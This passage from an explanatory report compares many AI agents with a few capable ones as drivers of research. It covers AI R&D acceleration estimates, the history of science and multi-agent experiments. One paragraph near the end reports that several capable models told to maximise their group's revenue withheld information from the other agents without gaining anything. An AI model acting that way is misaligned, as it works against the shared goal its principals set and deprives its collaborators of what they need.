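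The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The index covers mainly tasks with clear answers, where progress may be faster than in research as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said the missing details could help other developers speed up.

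*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes METR's figure of 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling the pace of progress would take 3.5 times as much labour if computing stayed fixed, but only twice as much if computing for experiments also doubled. On this basis, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training computing doesn't rule this out, because computing for experiments is a separate input.

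None of this evidence separates the effect of numbers from the effect of ability. Anthropic's researchers gained better models and ran more of them over the same period, so either change could have caused the acceleration. It would be far more informative to compare many copies of last year's model with fewer copies of this year's on the same research task, using equal computing power.

There is better evidence on what it takes to make a system more capable. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms as well as more computing, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that computing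 remains an important foundation for AI research.

On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), discussed pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 came mostly from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

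A developer who finds a better training method can therefore get more ability without a larger model, which lowers *g* and favours stronger agents. But o1 and o3 also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so part of their extra ability requires extra computing every time they run.

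## What the history of science shows about individuals and crowds

Growth figures can't show whether ideas come mainly from a few exceptional researchers or from everyone else, because a larger research population has more of both. To find out, sociologists and economists have examined who published what, which scientists independently made the same discovery, and what happened to research when leading scientists died or had to flee.

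### Unequal output

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers published by each of several thousand chemists. He found that the number of authors who make *n* contributions is about 1/*n*^*a* of the number who make one, where *a* is often nearly 2, as Black (2004) defines the rule in *Lotka's law*.

Suppose 1,000 people publish one paper each. If *a* is 2, about 250 people publish two papers, 111 publish three and 10 publish ten. If nobody publishes more than 100, there are about 1,635 authors. The 95 who publish ten or more make up 6% of the authors and write 45% of the papers.

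Lotka's list had 6,891 chemists, and the most prolific had 346 papers. About 60% of the contributors in his data made only one contribution, according to Coile (1977) in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*. Smolinsky (2015) re-examined the figures in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law* and found that a formula that falls off faster at the top fitted them better than Lotka's simple rule. Authors with hundreds of papers are therefore rarer than Lotka's rule predicts, but output is still very unequal.

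Large differences in output can come from smaller differences in ability. In the earlier example of a 20-step proof, a small difference in accuracy at each step led to a large difference in output. The number of papers is also a poor measure of their importance, so later researchers turned to citations.

### The Ortega hypothesis

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owed much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre" (translation printed in The Spectator, 1972). The Ortega hypothesis holds that great advances rest on many minor contributions. Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested it in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) by examining whose work physicists cited. They found that later discoveries used the work of a relatively small number of physicists, and that even minor papers relied disproportionately on eminent scientists. They concluded that large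 numbers of average scientists may contribute little through their research.

Later tests in sociology and criminology supported the Coles. The largest test, *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010), used about 870,000 papers from 2003. It found that the most-cited papers cited other highly cited work more often than ordinary papers did, whereas Ortega's view predicts that both would draw equally on middling work. To check whether this was only because people like to cite famous papers, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the test with references to papers from the previous year, before anyone could know which would become famous. The pattern hardly changed. It was strong in the life and health sciences but much weaker in the social sciences and in the physical sciences, which include physics, the Coles' own field.

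Citations are an imperfect record of what scientists used. They leave out technicians' work, and people sometimes cite papers they haven't read. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, found evidence of such unread citing in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis, where errors passed from one reference list to the next. Bornmann and colleagues point out that even the top papers cite a good deal of middling work, and that nobody knows whether those papers could have been written without it.

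A bigger difficulty is luck. Suppose 10,000 equally able scientists each have a 1% chance of making an important discovery. About 100 will succeed, and later papers will cite only those 100. A study of citations would find that 1% of scientists had done all the important work. But a government that had funded only 100 of the 10,000 from the start would have got about one discovery.

Citation counts alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the successful 100 were far more able. The difference is crucial for a developer who wants to copy the best researcher, because copying has a special benefit only if that researcher's success came from ability rather than luck. The repeated successes that Amodei noted among biologists are some evidence for ability, but they aren't conclusive.

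### Discoveries made more than once

If several people make the same discovery independently at the same time, it probably did not depend on one exceptional person. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently. As Kelly (2010) quotes them, five men each claimed to be the sole inventor of the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railroad. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once railroads and electric motors existed, somebody was bound to combine them.

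The sociologist Robert Merton extended the argument in 1961 with 264 cases. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He accepted that genius exists, and thought a great scientist makes many discoveries that would otherwise have taken a number of lesser scientists. If he was right, a genius and a crowd would find much the same things, differing mainly in how long they took.

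However, a list of discoveries that people made twice can't show how many they made only once. After someone publishes a result, others usually stop looking for it, so nobody learns whether they would have succeeded. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collects several attempts to measure the true rate:

- Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966. Some 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, this implies a rate of about 2.5% per project.
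- Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a shared databank before they publish. This let Hill and Stein see when separate teams had been working on the same thing, which happened for 2.9% of proteins.
- Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first inventor, even if someone else applied first, and so had to investigate rival claims. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds found 1,329 such decisions over a period in which inventors filed about 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of about 0.02%.

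Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would have happened if a discoverer had given up. If somebody else has a 2% chance of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years is 0.98^20, or 67%. The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what more researchers would achieve. The last column assumes ten times as many, all working independently.

| Yearly chance that someone else makes the discovery | Chance that nobody does in 20 years | The same with ten times as many researchers |
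|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% |
| 2% | 67% | 2% |
| 3% | 54% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 12% | Almost zero |

More researchers could therefore help enormously with discoveries that are within reach of ordinary researchers. The table assumes that the yearly chance of discovery stays the same, although new tools might raise it. It also assumes that the extra researchers don't all make the same choices.

Important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy therefore thinks that when an idea looks important in advance, plenty of other scientists could discover it if one didn't. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered, because few people are looking for them.

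*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) supports Merton's conclusion that breakthroughs usually have more than one independent discoverer, but rejects his mathematical model. In that model, each discovery has many potential discoverers, each with a small and independent chance of success. If an average of one succeeds per discovery, 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. The study examined 12,564 influential papers and found that a few problems had far more discoverers than the model predicts.

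But Li and colleagues count two papers as versions of the same breakthrough if both displace the same earlier paper, and that overlap doesn't prove that either team could have made the breakthrough without the other. For example, they treat Franklin and Gosling's work on the structure of DNA as an independent alternative to Watson and Crick's, even though Watson and Crick relied on Franklin's X-ray images.

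### When leading scientists die

Sudden deaths are a better test of how much one scientist matters, because their causes are unrelated to the state of the field. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It followed 5,267 star-collaborator pairs and compared the collaborators with similar scientists whose own star collaborators had survived.

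The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Collaborators of stars with good connections to the main funding agency lost no more than others, which suggests that losing a powerful friend does not explain the decline. Those whose topics were most similar to the star's lost the most. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the stars had been an irreplaceable source of ideas.

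*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the research areas of 452 star scientists who died with similar areas whose stars had lived. After a star's death, former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the area. Scientists who had never worked with the star published nearly 9% more, and within five years their extra papers had made up for the decline.

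The newcomers' additional papers were unusually good. They published about 38% more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1%, but no more of the least-cited papers. Many newcomers came from other fields. They addressed the area's main questions but mostly did not build on the star's work.

Stars rarely seem to have used control of money or journals to keep outsiders away. The prospect of challenging a famous scientist was apparently enough to deter them. Fewer outsiders entered areas where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to hold their position "a bit too long".

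The two studies are compatible. When a star scientist dies, collaborators lose ideas they can't get elsewhere, while the field finds other ideas, some of them very good. Neither study shows what the star would have discovered by living longer. Both cover the life sciences, where researchers tend to work in small, fairly separate areas, so the results may not apply to particle physics or mathematics.

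### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish and politically suspect people from public jobs, including university posts. German universities dismissed between 13 and 18% of their scientists in two years, according to *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (小野塚, 2012), a Japanese review of the research. Some departments lost more than half their staff, while others lost nobody. Many of those dismissed were better than average, including several Nobel Prize winners.

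*Peer effects in science*, by the economist Fabian Waldinger, uses differences between departments to measure how much physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities benefited from brilliant colleagues between 1925 and 1938. Scientists who stayed did not become less productive when their department lost colleagues, even very able ones. But losing a co-author reduced output by about 13% for an average physicist and 16.5% for an average chemist. Professors apparently gained from people who worked on the same problem, wherever those people were. Waldinger also found that the quality of a department mattered a great deal to its doctoral students.

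The departments themselves suffered for much longer. Waldinger's *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016) compared the dismissals with the wartime bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments typically differ), four times the effect of losing 10% of its buildings. Waldinger reports that bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but he told Clarivate that the dismissals had "effectively killed departments".

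Waldinger found that losing stars caused much larger declines than losing other scientists, because stars had attracted other good scientists to the department. Much of the damage therefore came from weaker hiring, which seems to explain how a department could decline for decades even though its remaining professors were as productive as before. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so science lost less than Germany did.

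### When war divides scientists

Wars can also show whether separate groups of scientists make the same discoveries. Clancy describes a 2018 study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and international conferences that included both sides largely stopped. The share of scientists' citations that went to work from the other side fell by 85% from its prewar level.

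Iaria and colleagues then measured how similar paper titles were. Before 1914, the title of an American paper resembled German titles about as closely as it resembled other American ones. During the war, titles from the two sides grew less alike every year, and they did not fully converge afterwards. If discoveries were waiting for anyone with the right training, the titles should have stayed more alike. But titles show which subjects people studied, and the war also changed what governments wanted them to study.

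Soviet mathematics is another example. Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed areas of mathematics that Americans had largely neglected. Around 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy takes the story from a study by Borjas and Doran, who also found that the arrival of Soviet mathematics made no dramatic difference to how much Americans published in total. Perhaps the most important results had already reached the United States, or both sides had found them.

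Separation can therefore produce variety, as it does in Zollman's model, but it can also make scientists less productive. Iaria and colleagues found that scientists who had relied on the latest foreign research published less in leading journals after 1914.

### Teams and the burden of knowledge

Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists have increasingly worked in teams. In a 2007 study of 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi reported this trend in nearly every field. Teams' papers also received more citations than papers by individuals, and the gap was growing. Citations exaggerate the advantage somewhat, because a team has more people to publicise its work and cite it later.

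In 2009, Jones proposed an explanation he called the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have to spend longer learning it or choose a narrower specialty. Narrow specialists then need one another to solve problems that cross their fields. Inventors did become older at the time of their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. The growing burden is one possible reason research productivity fell. It would also explain why teams grew, even if a team thinks no better than one person who knew everything its members know.

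Large teams may be better at some kinds of work than others. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. They found that large teams tended to develop existing ideas while small teams tended to disrupt them. Their evidence comes from the disruption index, which classifies later papers by what they cite. *F* is the number that cite only the paper in question, *B* is the number that cite both it and its sources, and *R* is the number that cite only its sources. The index is

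(*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*)

The score is based on the idea that a disruptive paper makes its sources unnecessary, so later authors stop citing them. A paper with *F* at 60, *B* at 20 and *R* at 120 scores 0.2. If the same paper also cited one very famous article, *R* might rise to 1,920 and the score would fall to 0.02, even though the discovery is the same.

*Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, by Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, reviews this and other problems. Reference lists have grown longer over time, which distorts comparisons between decades, and missing data can produce false scores. A 2025 re-analysis by Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli also found discrepancies in the relationship between disruption and team size. Leibel and colleagues then compared the index with what researchers in Norway thought of their own papers. The papers these researchers considered groundbreaking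 scored no higher on it than ordinary ones.

One reason may be that most breakthroughs don't overturn earlier work. Of 335 papers behind *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, 77% answered a known question and agreed with existing theory, and only 11% challenged earlier work. The index might still identify the rare paper that replaces an old idea, and other tests have given it some support. But it is weak evidence that small teams are better at making breakthroughs, and the same criticism applies to Li and colleagues, who used the index to find multiple discoveries. Small teams may also choose different problems, since some projects, such as building a particle accelerator, need many people.

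### Human limits that AI may not share

The burden of knowledge exists because people learn slowly and live short lives. Someone who begins training at 20 and retires at 65 has 37 years for research if training takes eight years, but only 30 if it takes 15. A developer trains a model once, and every copy begins with the same knowledge of many fields. The growth of human teams is therefore poor evidence that AI systems will need to work in teams. They might still work in teams for other reasons, such as to finish sooner.

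Death and emigration also matter less for AI models. Much of what the collaborators in Azoulay's study lost was presumably in the star's head, whereas a model's owner can keep its weights indefinitely. An AI laboratory could still lose access to a model that belongs to another company, or lose the tacit knowledge of the people who run the model. But models don't have to be recruited, and the long decline that Waldinger found apparently happened because departments that had lost famous scientists had trouble attracting others.

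The effect of prestige is harder to predict. Software agents have no careers to protect, so an owner could tell some of them to challenge the leading theory. But human scientists might hesitate to contradict a system with a long record of being right. The outsiders who revived fields after a star scientist's death also brought different knowledge. If researchers in every field used copies of one model, a newcomer from another field would bring less new knowledge.

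Scientists crowd into problems that look important and leave others almost untouched. AI agents could do the same, because the difficulty of recognising a promising problem doesn't depend on human lifespans or careers. An owner with many cheap agents could assign some to problems that look unpromising. But if the agents are copies that choose their own problems using the same judgement, they might all neglect the same ones.

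## Experiments comparing one agent with several

Researchers can test different ways of organising AI agents on the same task, which they can't do with the scientists of the past. They give a task to one agent, then to a team of agents that run on the same model with the same total token budget. Most of these experiments hold ability constant and change only the number of agents and how they communicate, so they are better evidence about how to organise agents than about whether a few very capable agents would do more than many human-level ones.

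### Dividing a fixed budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six sets of tasks that require an agent to use tools and react to what it finds. Every arrangement had the same instructions and tools, and an average of 4,800 tokens for reasoning.

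| Arrangement | How the agents work | Average success | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work apart, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate in rounds | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralised | A lead agent divides the task among three others and checks their work | 46.3% | 27.7 |
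| Hybrid | As in the centralised team, but the three can also write to each other | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Apart from the independent teams, the averages are close, but results on individual tasks differed widely. On questions for a junior financial analyst, single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time and centralised teams 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The work divides easily, since one agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations. On work like this, organisation can make up for a good deal of missing ability. The centralised average includes teams of quite weak models, yet it is well above the 46.5% that OpenAI's models, the strongest of the three families on general tests, scored alone.

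On a planning task in the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, independent teams 17.0% and the best teams 34.6%. To make a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which left only the third agent with anything useful to do, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

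Results on the other four sets of tasks fell in between. The best teams outperformed a single agent by 9.2% on web research and 5.6% on office work. Every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent at repairing software, and results on command-line tasks were mixed.

Communication also uses tokens from a fixed budget. If 4,800 tokens are spread evenly across turns, a single agent has about 670 per turn and a hybrid team has about 110.

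Kim and colleagues estimated from records of the agents' work that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, because the lead agent in a centralised team could catch mistakes before they reached the final answer. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. Wrong answers increased much less, with independent teams failing 63% of their tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2.

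The independent teams also had no way to pick the best attempt, because the last step pasted the three outputs together without a vote or a check. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence against using many agents in fields where checking is easy.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. When a single agent does well, a team has fewer failures to correct but still spends resources on messages. This rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of cases on the software and command-line tasks.

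The threshold does not always hold. Single agents succeeded at 62.9% of the office tasks, well above it, and decentralised teams still did slightly better. The effect of the threshold is also hard to separate from that of the kind of task, because single agents scored below 45% on the financial work, which was easy to divide, and above 45% on the Minecraft planning, which was sequential.

The statistical support is modest too. The formula Kim and colleagues fitted has a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in results held back from the fitting. It correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations, but it does not reliably predict success rates on a new kind of task. When they allowed for having only six sets of tasks, the term for the threshold was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105). The clearest remaining result was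 the unsurprising one that tasks which are easier for one agent are also easier for a team.

The claims have become more cautious. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (January 2026), Kim and Liu presented the results from the first 180 combinations as quantitative scaling principles. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule and say it is not a universal principle.

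A budget of 4,800 tokens is also tiny. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would need at least 100,000 tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. A team that uses half of its 4,800 tokens on messages has little left for reasoning, but the same messages might barely affect a team with a million tokens.

Kim and colleagues repeated the web research test on three newer models, now about a year old. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. Part of these gains may be luck, because the highest score among four arrangements tends to be partly due to chance. The fitted formula had predicted that hybrid teams would do best, at 56%, but they scored between 39% and 44%.

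They also tried 13 teams that mixed different models, which bears on the case for diverse agents. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. Only one of the 13 teams combined models from different companies, and it did badly. Singer and Garzino Demo could fairly reply that pairing a weak model with a strong one from the same company is a poor test of diversity.

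Centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models did 2 to 5 points better when a weak model led and strong models did the searching. The difference is small for a test of about 100 questions, but it appeared with all three companies' models.

### What a message can carry

Yudkowsky argued that a message contains much less than the thought behind it. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical version of this argument. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context that a single agent can see, including its earlier reasoning, and *M* a message that some agent writes using only *C*. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) measures how much *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then states that

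*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

A message based only on the context can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. Suppose four people are equally likely to have committed a crime, and the full case file shows which one did. The file provides two bits, enough to choose one of four. If a detective reports only that the culprit is one of two sisters, the report provides one bit, and a colleague who reads only that will accuse the wrong person half the time.

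The same reasoning applies to the lowest possible error rate. Someone with the whole file could write the summary themselves and then decide exactly as the colleague would, so their minimum can't be higher than the colleague's.

The theorem doesn't cover a team whose members gather new information. If a second detective interviews another witness, the report contains something that was never in the file. The theorem also assumes ideal readers, while real models overlook things in long or confusing texts. If *C̃* is the part of the context that a model uses, *I*(*Y*; *C̃*) may well be smaller than *I*(*Y*; *M*), and a good summary then helps.

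It also doesn't account for the effort of computing. The product of two large primes determines both primes, so a message that names them adds no information in this sense, but it could save the recipient years of computing. In much of mathematics, too, the axioms and the question already settle the answer, and the difficulty lies in working it out.

Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require chaining several facts together. They used four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools, and capped the thinking tokens each arrangement could use. In the sequential team, each agent does one step and passes a message to the next. The role team has two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the ensemble, agents answer separately and a judge chooses one answer. The table gives average accuracy across the models and both sets of questions.

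| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor any team can reason usefully. At 1,000, the single agent is three points ahead of the best team. At 10,000, its lead over three of the teams has almost disappeared, but the sequential team is still about four points behind. That team resembles a single agent whose reasoning has been split into messages, so its deficit is probably the best measure here of how much performance is lost by passing messages.

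With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, the best teams scored slightly higher than the single agent at 10,000 tokens. On one set of questions, the ensemble scored 71.9% and the single agent 69.2%. On the other, debate scored 45.8% and the single agent 42.8%. Tran and Kiela treat such gaps as statistical ties, but the results still don't fit the idea that better models benefit less from working in a team.

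Equal token caps didn't lead to equal token use, either. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 260 tokens of visible reasoning when working alone and 530 in a sequential team, yet the single agent was more accurate. On 124 of the 1,175 questions, only the single agent was right, and on 72, only the team was. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other possible links in the chain. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but more often led it away from the question. Always choosing the correct answer when either had found it would have given 39% accuracy, compared with 33% for the single agent. Here too, much of a team's potential value depends on checking which answer is right.

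To imitate a model that can't use its context well, Tran and Kiela corrupted the text before one of the models read it. The single agent was still ahead when 30% of the tokens were replaced at random, but the sequential team did better when 70% were replaced. Hiding tokens had a similar effect. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent kept its lead. Real documents rarely have 70% of their text corrupted, so the experiment shows that a sequential team can overtake a single agent, but not how often this happens in practice.

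### Searches too big for one agent

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a task that avoids the inequality in both ways, because the agents collect new information and find more than one agent could consider at once. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents. Each subagent searches the web separately, with its own limit on how much text it can consider at once, and returns a summary. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test.

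In one test, the task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team of agents divided up the companies and found the names, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed to find them all.

The comparison did not control for the amount of computing used. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. If those ratios held in the test, the team got nearly twice the score with nearly four times the tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says its teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

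A team still has advantages over a single agent, which can't make good use of more tokens once its memory is full. Anthropic's lead agent had to save its plan separately because the system would cut off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. Working in parallel also reduced the time for complex questions by up to 90%, which may be worth the money to a company that needs an answer the same day.

Anthropic also found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did. This is the closest these experiments come to directly comparing ability with quantity, and ability helped more, even on a task that suits many agents.

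The company warned in 2025 that such teams were a poor fit for most programming, where one part of the work depends on another. Dividing up the research was also difficult. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions. When asked about a shortage of computer chips, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on current supply chains. Defenders of many copies point out that an owner can give every copy a different task, but this works only if someone describes the tasks carefully enough.

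### Adding more agents

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on software engineering, Frederick Brooks argued that adding people to a project can make it less productive. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for the same effect among AI agents. They had between one and 32 agents build eight web applications, such as a library system and an online shop. Tokens per agent fell as the number of agents grew to about eight, then rose.

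Wu and colleagues call eight agents the empirical optimum, but they base this on tokens per agent, a strange measure because adding an agent that did nothing would improve it. If one agent uses 10,000 tokens to build a shop and eight agents use 40,000 to build the same shop, tokens per agent halve while the total quadruples. Total tokens rose with every increase in the number of agents, and this part of the study did not measure whether larger teams built better software.

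Kim and colleagues measured success for teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while debating teams of the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. Kim and colleagues project from their data on smaller teams that ten agents would need about 157 turns for work that takes one agent seven turns. These teams are far smaller than those developers have used on open problems in mathematics, and they share a budget, which larger runs would not have to do.

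A different structure can slow the growth in communication. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues gave each agent a special role and sent most messages through a coordinator, so that the number of links grows in proportion to the number of agents instead of the square of that number. On five applications, this team completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code, a single coding agent, completed 82.0%, which is close to a draw on so few tasks. They used about the same number of tokens, but the team took a third longer.

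Some failures of agents working together have little to do with how many messages they exchange. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (June 2026) reported that two models working together on code did worse than one alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models instructed to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information from the others even though they gained nothing by it.

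This is a problem for Patel's automated firm, which depends on copies with one shared aim working together almost perfectly. These agents had the same instructions and still failed to help each other, but the remedies were fairly simple. Small rewards for sharing led models that had withheld information to cooperate, and explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the results of models that tried to cooperate but weren't very competent at it. The owner of a large group of copies could apply both remedies.

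### Several voices in one model

A single model may already get some of the benefits of a team by arguing with itself. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Kim and Lai's group, which includes two of the three writers of the *Science* essay on collective intelligence, studied reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. On 8,262 problems, they compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with similar models that had not had this training.

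Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked every question followed by an answer, change of viewpoint, internal disagreement and reconciliation of views in each text. These were much more common in the reasoning models' texts than in the ordinary models', even when the texts were of similar length. Gemini also estimated how many distinct voices each text contained, described their personalities and expertise, and assigned every word to one of them. It found five voices in a reasoning model's attempt at a chemistry problem, including a sceptic who kept questioning the assumptions. In the ordinary model's attempt, it found one voice, a generalist.

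To check the method, Kim, Lai and colleagues gave Gemini transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number, and it attributed 82% of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. Gemini can therefore tell real people apart, but this doesn't establish that a text in which one mind changes its opinion has several speakers.

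The researchers then intervened inside a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each respond to something fairly specific. One feature was active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. They tested the model on number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be solved with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model checked its answers more often and tried more approaches. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

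This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model and observed the effect. But they chose that feature deliberately, and strengthening a conversational feature chosen at random raised accuracy by only about four points more than strengthening an unrelated one. Most of the improvement may come from a habit of stopping to reconsider, which doesn't require anything like a conversation.

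Kim, Lai and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself. It learned faster when it was first shown examples of dialogue, reaching 38% after 40 steps of training, compared with 28% for a copy first shown the same problems solved in a monologue. The gap was larger for a second small model, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps.

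Both sides can cite these results. A single model can apparently debate with itself and avoid the information lost when agents exchange messages, but the best single reasoners also work rather like a group. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to choose between these readings. However, the voices in a model's reasoning share one set of weights, so, like copies of one model, they can't fill the gaps in its training.

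*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a later study of reasoning models, distinguishes how common a behaviour is from how strongly it correlates with correct answers, because long deliberation is easy to mistake for reliable reasoning. It finds that reasoning models recover better from errors on long problems, but that ordinary models can do better when a problem only requires recognising its logical form quickly. Internal debate, like a team, seems to be worth the extra computation only on some tasks.

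Developers can also move the benefits of a team into a single model. *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving* (2026) describes experiments in which several models worked on a problem together and each then trained on the group's output. Across 15 tasks, the individual models improved by 8.0% on average. Teams of the improved models did 14.9% better than the original teams, so collaboration was still useful after the training. The developer has to pay for the team's work and the training, but can then run the improved model alone.

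## What the AI discoveries of 2026 show

The matched-budget experiments used small teams on tasks with known answers. In 2026 developers ran much larger groups of agents on unsolved problems, mostly in mathematics. Nobody designed these runs as comparisons, but some developers have published how many agents they used, how long the work took and what people contributed.

### What Lean checks

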